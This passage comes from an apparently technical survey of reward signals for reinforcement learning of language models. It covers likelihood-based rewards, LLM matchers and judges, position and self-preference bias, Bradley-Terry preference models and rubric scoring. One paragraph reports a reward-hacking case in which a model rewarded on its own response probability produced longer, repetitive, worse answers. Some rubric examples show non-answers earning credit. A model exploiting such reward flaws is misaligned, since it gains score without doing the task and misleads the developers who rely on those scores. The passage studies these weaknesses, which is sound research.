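The first two rows support the modest claim that the probability works about as well as a matcher and needs no second model. VeriFree's lead over the matcher disappeared with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 46.9% to 47.0%. RLPR's lead over a rule-based checker was larger with Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.3% to 38.5%.

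The gain over supervised training in the last row is much larger, but NOVER did worse on a test called FANToM, scoring 23.4% against 29.7% for supervised training. Some FANToM questions have false premises, such as asking what someone thought of a film that the others discussed while that person was away. Supervised training can include refusals of such questions that the model would never sample itself.

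Tang and colleagues aimed at long references with JEPO, which starts from the log-probability. Averaging logarithms over many pieces of reasoning gives a lower bound on the quantity they wanted to maximise, the logarithm of the reference's overall probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log P(a^* \mid Q,z)\big] \;\leq\; \log \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(a^* \mid Q,z)\big]$$

If the reference has probability 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.001 after another, the average of the logarithms is −3.5 and the logarithm of the average is −0.8. One failure therefore outweighs a success when the logarithms are averaged. To avoid this, JEPO takes the logarithm of the average probability over a group of pieces of reasoning, typically four. On school competition problems, it did about as well on test questions as training with a symbolic checker. On written proofs, it made the references more probable than supervised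 training did.

JEPO failed on proofs when Tang and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by length. The division does not cancel in JEPO because the method averages the group's probabilities afterwards.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards under the same conditions, subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, and on a collection of proofs. "Most probable" means the model always picked the most likely next token of its answer.

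| Training | MATH, most probable answer | MATH, sampled answer | MATH, perplexity of reference | Proofs, perplexity of reference | Proofs, tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | 3.27 | 226 |
| 0/1 reward | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | – | – |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | 2.77 | 5 |
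| Supervised, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 | 2.77 | 5 |

With short answers, the choice of reward hardly affects which answer is most probable, so training on the log-probability did no visible damage of the kind Zhou and colleagues feared. It did lower accuracy on sampled answers, because the model spreads its probability over several plausible answers. A model trained on the plain probability can become confidently wrong, because it loses almost no reward when the reference's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

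On proofs, the probability reward had no effect, as expected, because multiplying the probabilities of many tokens gives a number close to zero. The log-probability reward worked, but only by eliminating the reasoning, which shrank to five tokens of formatting. This amounted to supervised training with more computation. Before training, longer reasoning went with a lower log-probability for the reference, which may have started the collapse. Penalties for short reasoning prevented the collapse but made the results worse. Tang and colleagues did surpass supervised training on proofs, with roughly ten times as much training. Both studies measured success on proofs by the probability of the reference, so neither shows that the models wrote better proofs.

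The advantage of averaging also depends on the length of the reference. On MATH, averaging scored about one point higher than the product. Yu and colleagues included longer references, and when they replaced the average with the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) tested two variants of this reward, log-probability and negative perplexity, and reported the better one for each task. The paper is mainly about another way of computing advantages, but the comparison below uses standard methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The word-overlap reward combines token F1 and ROUGE-L.

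| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Countdown (number puzzle) | DeepMath (harder mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Supervised | 68.3% | 40.7% | 35.7% |
| Word overlap | 64.0% | 45.1% | 38.5% |
| Better of the two probability rewards | 71.2% | 2.2% | 37.7% |
| Exact checker | 73.5% | 57.7% | 50.9% |

The probability reward failed completely on Countdown, which asks for an expression that combines four numbers into 24. Many expressions can be correct, but the reference contains only one. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 24 as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 or as (1 + 2 + 3) × 4. Having a single reference can't fully explain the failure, because supervised training and word overlap relied on the same references and did far better.

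### One wording among many

When several strings are correct, the probability of one of them is only part of the model's chance of answering correctly. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) gives an example from a model searching for a date. After an unhelpful search, the mean log-probability per token was −5.78 for "25 May 1965" and −3.38 for "May 25, 1965", so the second wording was about eleven times as probable per token.

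A low probability does less harm than it seems to, because training compares pieces of reasoning about the same reference. If c is the meaning of the reference, then

$$P(a^* \mid Q,z) = P(c \mid Q,z)\; P(a^* \mid c, Q, z)$$

The model's probability of the reference is the probability that it gives the right answer in any wording, multiplied by the probability that it then uses the reference's wording. Suppose the second probability is 1/1,000 whatever the reasoning. Reasoning that leads to the right answer 90% of the time then gets a reward of 0.0009, and reasoning that leads there 5% of the time gets 0.00005. The ratio is still 18 to 1, and GRPO's advantages are unchanged. But if the reasoning also affects the wording, the model can gain reward by imitating the reference's style.

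The argument also does not cover cases where correct answers differ in meaning. Reasoning that correctly identifies the flood makes the reference sentence about the girder less probable, so training discourages that reasoning.

Summing the probabilities of all correct answers would solve both problems, but Tang and colleagues point out that this requires listing them all. A partial list is possible. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the answers to mathematics problems and saw slight improvements, and *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* adds up the support for several references. The mathematics result is weak evidence about prose, where a partial list would miss far more correct wordings.

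*NOVER* can also train a model to write stories without a reference story. It uses the story in place of the reasoning and an assessment based on a list of criteria in place of the reference. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one story-writing task from 50.8% to 64.4%.

### Relying on the model's own probabilities

The reward is only as good as the model's estimate of what follows from its reasoning. A model that can already produce the answer may assign the reference a high probability even after worthless reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested the score against human judgements of responses to 50 general questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, reports that a correct response outscored a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a trained matcher and 61% for fixed rules. The matcher and the rules give yes-or-no verdicts, which produce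 many ties. Ties count as half, so the comparison somewhat favours the probability. Zhou and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and the average probability of the reference during training, but this is weaker evidence because any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate.

The reference at least ties the score to something outside the model. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a reward that included the probability of the model's own response. Under that reward, responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

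Even with a reference, training can be unstable. In early versions of NOVER, the reasoning sometimes grew into long, garbled text or shrank to a keyword. To address this, NOVER regularly updates the scoring copy of the model, withholds the reward from badly formatted responses, and adds a bonus for reasoning that is both shorter and better than others in its group.

Finally, the method scores reasoning, so it can't grade another model's final answer. A fixed model can score reasoning it didn't write, as in the test by Yu and colleagues, but it would give full marks to a response that reasons correctly and then states the wrong answer. It also can't score an answer given without reasoning. To compare their trained models, Zhou and colleagues therefore used mainly multiple-choice tests, while Yu and colleagues and *NOVER* used language models to grade open answers. *Checking the Checkers* notes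 that the same method gets different scores in different papers depending on the grader.

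## Language models as graders, with and without a reference

A language model can also grade a finished answer. Given a reference answer, it acts as a matcher and checks whether the response means the same thing. Without a reference, it acts as a judge and checks whether the response is correct. Researchers often call both "LLM-as-a-judge", but a matcher only has to recognise a paraphrase, while a judge has to recall or derive the answer.

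### A prompt for each task

Chandak and colleagues wrote a prompt for each task. Shortened and applied to the bridge question, the matcher's prompt looks like this:

> Decide whether the response matches the reference answer. The response may use different words, be more specific or add other correct answers, but it must cover everything in the reference. Don't assess whether the response is correct. Output 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
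>
> Question: Why did the bridge close?
> Reference answer: Inspectors found that the main girder was cracked.
> Response: A flood had washed out the riverbed under one pier.

The judge's prompt leaves out the reference:

> Decide, as far as you know, whether the response is correct. It must answer the question fully and must not be vague. Output 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.
>
> Question: Why did the bridge close?
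> Response: A flood had washed out the riverbed under one pier.

A grader that followed these instructions perfectly would give the verdicts below. The last column assumes that the judge also has the council's records.

| Response | Correct? | Matcher | Judge with the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| First paraphrase | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Second paraphrase | Yes | 0 | 1 |
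| Other true cause | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Fluent wrong answer | No | 0 | 0 |
| Negated reference | No | 0 | 0 |

The matcher rejects "Its biggest steel beam had begun to split" because it doesn't mention an inspection. A shorter reference, "The main girder was cracked", would avoid this, but no rewording would make the matcher accept the answer about the flood.

A judge without the records can only assess whether a response is plausible. Councils do close bridges after lorries hit them, so the fluent wrong answer could easily pass.

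### Agreement on questions with one answer

Chandak and colleagues first compared the two methods on the hardest problems in MATH, where a program can check the final answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and the table shows each method's agreement with the program.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 as matcher (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
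| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.72 |
| Option-by-option verification | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likeliest option | 0.07 |

DeepSeek-V3 did far better as a matcher than as a judge, and a matcher about 400 times smaller was almost as good.

The last three methods test Qwen2.5-7B again in another format instead of grading its free-text responses. In option-by-option verification, the model considers each option separately and passes only if it accepts the correct one and rejects all the others. In the likeliest-option method, a program compares the probabilities the model gives the options after reading the question, so the model can't write out any reasoning. These figures therefore show how well success in one format predicts success in another. Option-by-option verification put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the matcher's 52%, but its low π means that the two often passed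 the model on different problems. In 85% of the disagreements between ordinary multiple choice and free text, the model passed the multiple-choice version but got the free-text version wrong.

Two of the researchers graded by hand about 800 responses to each of GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which have answers in ordinary language. Qwen3-4B, used as a matcher, agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other, and the larger DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Scout were within the human range. Judges without a reference did clearly worse. More than 80% of the errors DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made as judges were false positives, in which they accepted wrong answers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports similar leniency in three languages.

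Graders that compare answers with a reference tend to be too strict rather than too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were true but less specific than the official ones. The overall agreement of 88.3% corresponds to a π of 0.74.

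When answers are short and unambiguous, a language model that checks them against a reference can be as reliable as a person. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) had two annotators check 400 short responses against reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the two annotators at kappas of 0.97 and 0.93, and the annotators agreed with each other at 0.95.

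Matching also costs little. Models write shorter responses when a question has no options, and Chandak and colleagues found that this saving roughly offset the cost of running the matcher. Replacing one matcher with another did not significantly change the ranking of the tested models.

These results apply only to questions with a single correct answer. The automatic filter and the annotators' selection together would leave about 28% of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions.

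### When the reference is one of several answers

Suppose a model names the crack as the cause half the time and the flood the other half. Both answers are correct, but a matcher with only the crack as its reference scores the model at 50%. An agreement study might not reveal the problem, because people grading against the same reference would reject the flood too. The matcher could have a π of 1 and still halve the model's score.

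In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) avoided this by having annotators look up the facts without seeing the references. They used EVOUNA, a collection of answers to trivia and search questions that people had already marked against lists of references. About 30% of the sampled answers marked wrong were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were factually wrong. In their development data, a language model used as a matcher wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5. Most of the wrong rejections came from incomplete references.

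A matching answer is therefore good evidence of correctness, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence of an error. Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, around this difference:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question, and a second call condenses the results into a short factual note. Neither step uses the answer under review, so the answer can't influence which evidence the grader finds.
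2. The grader receives the question, references, note and answer. It fills in a form about how the answer relates to the references and the note, whether the answer seems right from the grader's own knowledge, and whether it contains a serious error.
3. A program converts the form into a score. A match with a reference earns 1. Otherwise the note decides, with 1 for support and 0 for contradiction. If an answer differs from the references and the note doesn't settle the matter, the grader's own knowledge earns the answer 0.75, 0.5 or 0. A serious error cuts any of these scores by three quarters.

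(The final score also gives a 10% weight to the grader's overall estimate that the answer is correct.)

The table compares FactForm with other graders on new answers. It shows the average score given to wrong answers and the average shortfall from a perfect score for correct ones, both of which should be 0.

| Grader | Score given to wrong answers | Score withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
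| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Language model as matcher, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| BEM, a small trained matcher | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| PEDANTS, a small trained matcher | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

FactForm withheld much less credit from correct answers than the language-model matcher, but gave more credit to wrong ones. BEM and PEDANTS, both trained specifically to recognise equivalent answers, were by far the most lenient. A general language model with a suitable prompt was the better matcher here, though it needs much more computation.

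FactForm can't help if the relevant facts aren't on Wikipedia, as they probably wouldn't be for a small town's bridge. Another option is to give the grader the material the answer should be based on, such as the council's records. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on claims that language models had made from source texts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a grader flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. Access to the sources mattered much more than the choice of grader. The three graders scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the sources and 0.78 to 0.80 with them, although their prices differed at least tenfold.

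A reference answer helped graders on questions with one answer, but it was a poor substitute for the source text when many answers were acceptable. On summaries of news articles, a grader with a correct reference summary but no article had a balanced accuracy of 0.55, slightly below its 0.57 with neither. Adding the reference summary to the article made the grader worse, removing 82% of the article's improvement in precision (the share of flagged errors that were real). The grader may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

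### Judges that can't answer the question

Leaving out the reference avoids this problem, but the grader must then rely on its own knowledge. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested what happens when that knowledge is wrong. They collected 1,200 responses to questions about mathematics, reasoning and finance, and had three analysts mark each one as correct or incorrect. Language models then graded the responses with no reference, with a reference written by the grader, and with one written or corrected by a person. The table shows the graders' agreement with the analysts, corrected for chance and split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly when asked it directly.

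| Grader | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, own reference | Answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

The graders were only slightly better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. References they wrote barely helped, because those were usually wrong too. With human references, the graders did about as well on these questions as on the others. Good references could also make up for a weaker grader. Qwen2.5-7B given human references agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o given model-written ones.

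A high average can hide this weakness if the grader can answer most of the questions correctly. The weakness matters most for difficult questions and for new models that may be more capable than the grader.

References also contain errors. MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversations for comparing models, came with references written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they examined were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3, so a matcher that follows it rejects every correct answer to that question.

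However, matchers don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different answers and found that graders often relied on their own beliefs instead. A matcher that does this is in effect a judge. It may occasionally overrule a faulty reference, but it will be unreliable on the questions where it most needs a reference.

### Scores and comparisons

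Many tasks have no clear line between right and wrong, so developers ask a grader to score a response or choose between two. A score is simple to use as a reward. For example, in *CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a method for answering questions about three-dimensional scenes, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 5. A program converts the ratings to values between 0 and 1, so a 4 becomes 0.75.

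Scores depend on the scale, and two graders may use the same scale differently. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ratings by people and language models on three scales and found that the two agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. But a short scale produces many ties. If a grader gives every answer in a GRPO group a 4, the group contributes nothing to training, even if some answers are better than others.

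Comparing two responses can reveal smaller differences than scoring them separately, because the grader reads both together. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a typical prompt, in which the grader picks the better of two responses or declares a tie, and must ignore their order and length. But a comparison doesn't show whether either response is good. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers also takes 120 verdicts, or 240 if the grader reads each pair in both orders, while scoring each answer once takes 16.

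To reduce the cost, developers can compare every answer with the same fixed response. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of reward with scores from 1 to 10 in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two models with GRPO on 7,500 requests from real users, using the same large Qwen3 model as grader. The comparison method rewarded an answer if the grader preferred it to a response by GPT-4o. The table shows average results on five tests of chat and writing, graded by GPT-4o.

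| Model | Before | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Comparisons did better on average but slightly worse on creative writing and on one of the two versions of the Arena-Hard chat test. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing, because only the comparison grader received GPT-4o's response, which could serve as an example of a good answer. Several of the final measures were also based on comparisons, which may have favoured the model trained that way.

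*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as pairwise judges. On JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4. Judges without references have therefore become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones since the earlier studies, at least when one of the two responses is certain to be right.

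On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences, the judges' kappas were much closer together, at 0.38 to 0.51, and their percentage agreement was 79% to 85%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If people chose the first response, the second response and a tie equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages exclude pairs that people called a tie, and the kappas probably include them, which would explain much of the gap.

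A judge that does well on one test may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

### Position bias

A pairwise judge may favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure this by running every pair in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. The models' built-in reasoning was turned off where possible, so these figures may not apply when it is on.

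A small average bias can hide many unstable verdicts, because a preference for the first response in some pairs can cancel out a preference for the second in others. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict. For GPT-4o-mini, this happened in 13% of pairs on MT-Bench and 38% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 8% to 25%. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that position matters most when the two responses are close in quality.

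The position a judge favours can also change with the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of news summaries from SummEval on which a judge's verdict changed when the order of the summaries was swapped.

| Judge | Conflicting pairs | Chose the first position both times | Chose the second position both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
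| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second position here, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the second position is almost total in the table, yet its average bias on MT-Bench was only 4.1 points. Developers therefore have to measure position bias on their own task and prompt.

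Repeating the same comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent. Qwen3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability (0.99) of the judges for which Norman and colleagues measured it, and also the largest position bias.

The usual correction for position bias is to run both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses this rule and treats all other pairs as ties. This doubles the number of judge calls and discards many close comparisons. Choosing the order at random needs no extra calls and removes the bias from a large average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable, which matters if each one is used as a reward. The judge can also be trained to be consistent. The 2026 review describes work by Whitehouse and colleagues (2025),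 who rewarded a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as for being correct. Scoring each response in a separate prompt avoids position bias.

### Length and self-preference

Earlier studies found that judges favoured longer responses regardless of quality. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become much smaller, at least with their prompt.

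The result is surprisingly low. In the Chatbot Arena comparisons that Chang and colleagues used to test BLEU, people chose the longer response 65% of the time, so a judge that agrees with people should also choose longer responses more often, even if it has no length bias. MT-Bench may differ from Chatbot Arena in this respect, or the correlation may be a poor measure of the effect.

AlpacaEval, one of the tests that Huang and colleagues used, corrects for length by estimating how often a model would win if both responses were equally long. The correction lowered the win rate from 38.9% to 35.0% for the Llama model trained on scores, and raised it from 66.3% to 68.3% for the Qwen3 model trained on comparisons.

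Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. Researchers have to compare the judge's verdicts with people's to measure it, since a strong model's responses may really be better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that familiarity causes the bias, with judges preferring text to which they assign a high probability, whoever wrote it. If so, using a judge from another developer may not remove all of the bias, because models trained on similar data will assign high probabilities to similar text.

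Such preferences have less effect when the grader has a reference. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference in three matchers. In the study with 400 short responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades matched people's about as well for its own responses as for GPT-4o's. Krumdick and colleagues report that human-written references also reduced self-preference in their graders.

### Panels and human checks

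Developers often combine several graders. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Real panels fall in between. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts that another kind of automatic grader had given on medical answers. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 56% of the time, when 28% would be expected if their errors were independent. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. The three language models that rated the Reddit answers for Krishnappa and colleagues agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's α (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several graders) of at least 0.85. However, the answers they rated included some to the wrong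 question, which are easy to recognise.

Panels are better at correcting differences in strictness. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German law exams, takes the median score of three graders, so one unusually harsh or generous grader has little influence. The graders also mark three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to another case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A grader that gives high marks to the last two is rewarding legal style or relevance instead of legal analysis.

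People can also grade a small sample of the responses, and their grades can be used to correct the automatic scores. If a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 responses, but its acceptance rate on a sample of 200 is ten percentage points higher than people's, the corrected estimate is 70%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The estimate from the 200 labels would then be no more precise than one from 400 labels without a judge, however many responses the judge had graded.

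## Scoring without a reference answer, by preference models and rubrics

A judge without a reference answer needs another standard of quality. Developers can train a preference model, which learns the standard from people's choices between answers, or write a rubric, which states it as a list of criteria. Both work for questions with many good answers, including those with no clear line between right and wrong.

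### Turning choices into scores

To train a preference model, developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which computes token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on thousands of people's choices so that it learns to score any answer.

Most preference models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If two answers have the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

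$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. If $r_w$ is the preferred answer's score and $r_l$ the other's, the loss for one pair is

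$$-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose someone prefers the reference answer about the cracked girder to the fluent wrong answer about the lorry, but the model currently scores them 0.2 and 1.0. The model then gives that choice a probability of σ(−0.8), or 0.31, for a loss of 1.17. At these scores, the loss falls with a slope of 0.69 per point as the first score rises or the second drops. If training moves each score by 0.69, they become 0.89 and 0.31, the probability rises to 0.64 and the loss falls to 0.44. If the model had put the girder answer 3 points ahead, the slope would have been only 0.05, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

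In Bradley and Terry's setting, every competitor has its own score, like a player in a chess league. A preference model instead computes the score from the text, so it can score answers that nobody has compared. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that existing theory about how neural networks learn to estimate probabilities doesn't carry over directly, because a single network scores both answers.

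### Why the scores have no zero

Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the difference between them, so the probability and the loss stay the same. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the zero point by convention, requiring all the scores to sum to zero. Because people compare only answers to the same question, a preference model could also add 5 points to every answer about bridges and subtract 5 from every poem without changing its loss.

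A score of 4.2 therefore doesn't show that an answer is good. If all the answers to a question are wrong, one of them still gets the highest score. A developer who needs the probability that an answer is correct, for example to decide whether to show it to a user, has to add a separate calibration step (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). GRPO isn't affected, because subtracting the group's mean cancels any constant added to all the group's scores.

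The formula also assumes that answers can be placed on a single scale of preference. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the formula implies that they choose A over C 84% of the time. If they instead tend to choose C over A, no set of scores can fit all three results.

Scores that fit people's choices perfectly may still not measure quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the scores also reflect people's habits, such as a liking for familiar formats. If careful readers would score answer A 0.5 points above answer B, but habit adds 0.8 to B, the fitted scores put B ahead by 0.3.

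### Averaging different people's preferences

A single score per answer also has to stand for people who disagree. Suppose readers of the bridge question compare three correct answers: a sentence, a paragraph and a full page. Sixty per cent of readers like shorter answers better. The other forty per cent like the paragraph best, then the page, and find the sentence too brief. If all pairs are compared equally often, the results are:

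| Answer | Preferred to the sentence | Preferred to the paragraph | Preferred to the page | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Paragraph | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Page | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

Most readers prefer the sentence to either alternative, but the paragraph gets the highest score. This happens because the slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score is the difference between that answer's predicted and actual wins. At the best fit this slope is zero, so the scores rank the answers by their total wins. Ranking by total wins is an election rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training applies this rule whenever unrecorded differences between people affect their choices.

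The result depends on which answers people compare. If the page had been left out, the sentence would have come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand the rule could exploit this through the comparisons they provide, and that averaging can erase rare but important preferences. Predicting what a particular person will like is harder still. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, didn't exceed 76% accuracy in any subject area.

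### Accuracy, and models that write a critique

In *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) distinguishes preference models that output only a number from generative ones, which write a critique. A generative preference model may be an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate answers or one trained specifically to do so.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on research reports, most of them between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. The task was to pick the best of two, three or four reports on the same question. The reports in each set differed in length by at most 10%, so a model couldn't succeed by picking the longest.

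| Model | Output | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | Text | 92% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruction-tuned | Text | 81% | 85% |
| Prometheus, 7 billion parameters | Text | 50% | 31% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Score | 68% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B preference model | Score | 66% | 70% |

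The large generative models did much better than the preference models. Writing text can't fully explain this, because Prometheus also writes text and did no better than guessing. The successful generative models were also larger and could compare reports side by side. The correct choices came from scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini gave using detailed rubrics, and people removed only the cases where they completely disagreed, so the test may favour models that judge as those two do.

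Accuracy also varies greatly with the test. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, report that RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason before judging, picked the better of two chat answers 95% of the time on RewardBench. It reached at most 37% on the instruction-following part of the test's successor, RewardBench 2. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts from people, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes its usual format as one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would give 25%.

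Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tested recent models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on several preference datasets. Five of the models agreed with the labels 75% to 76% of the time on HelpSteer2, where annotators rated the answers, but only 58% to 61% of the time on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes.

A critique can reveal when a model makes the right choice for a bad reason, which can't be checked if the model outputs only a number. *EnGRICH* (2026) measures how well a critique's reasons agree with human feedback on a pair of answers. It has GPT-5.5 turn the feedback into a checklist and match it with the claims in the critique. If a critique makes five claims and three match a checklist of four points, its F1 is 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 0.67.

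### A rubric for the bridge question

Teachers used rubrics long before AI developers did. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which rate several qualities separately, from atomic ones, which consist of yes-or-no criteria. If criterion j has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when a response meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual score is

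$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The table applies a rubric with four criteria to the reference answer and to a second answer, "The main girder was cracked, a flood had washed out the riverbed under one pier, and a lorry had struck the railing."

| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the main girder was cracked | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| Says that a flood had washed out the riverbed under a pier | 3 | Fail | Pass |
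| Gives no false cause | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Says that the bridge closed in March | 1 | Fail | Fail |
| Score | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first answer is true but incomplete, and the second names both real causes but adds a false one. Their scores are equal, so GRPO would reinforce them equally. Changing the scoring weights would give these two answers different scores but could make others tie.

The rubric also gives 0.6 to an answer that mentions only the flood, because the rubric's author knew about both causes. Matchers could not score such an answer correctly. But the rubric gives credit to answers that don't explain the closure. "Inspectors found that the main girder was not cracked" passes the third criterion because it names no cause, and scores 0.3. "I don't know" gets the same score, and "The council closed the bridge in March" scores 0.4 without answering the question.

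### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

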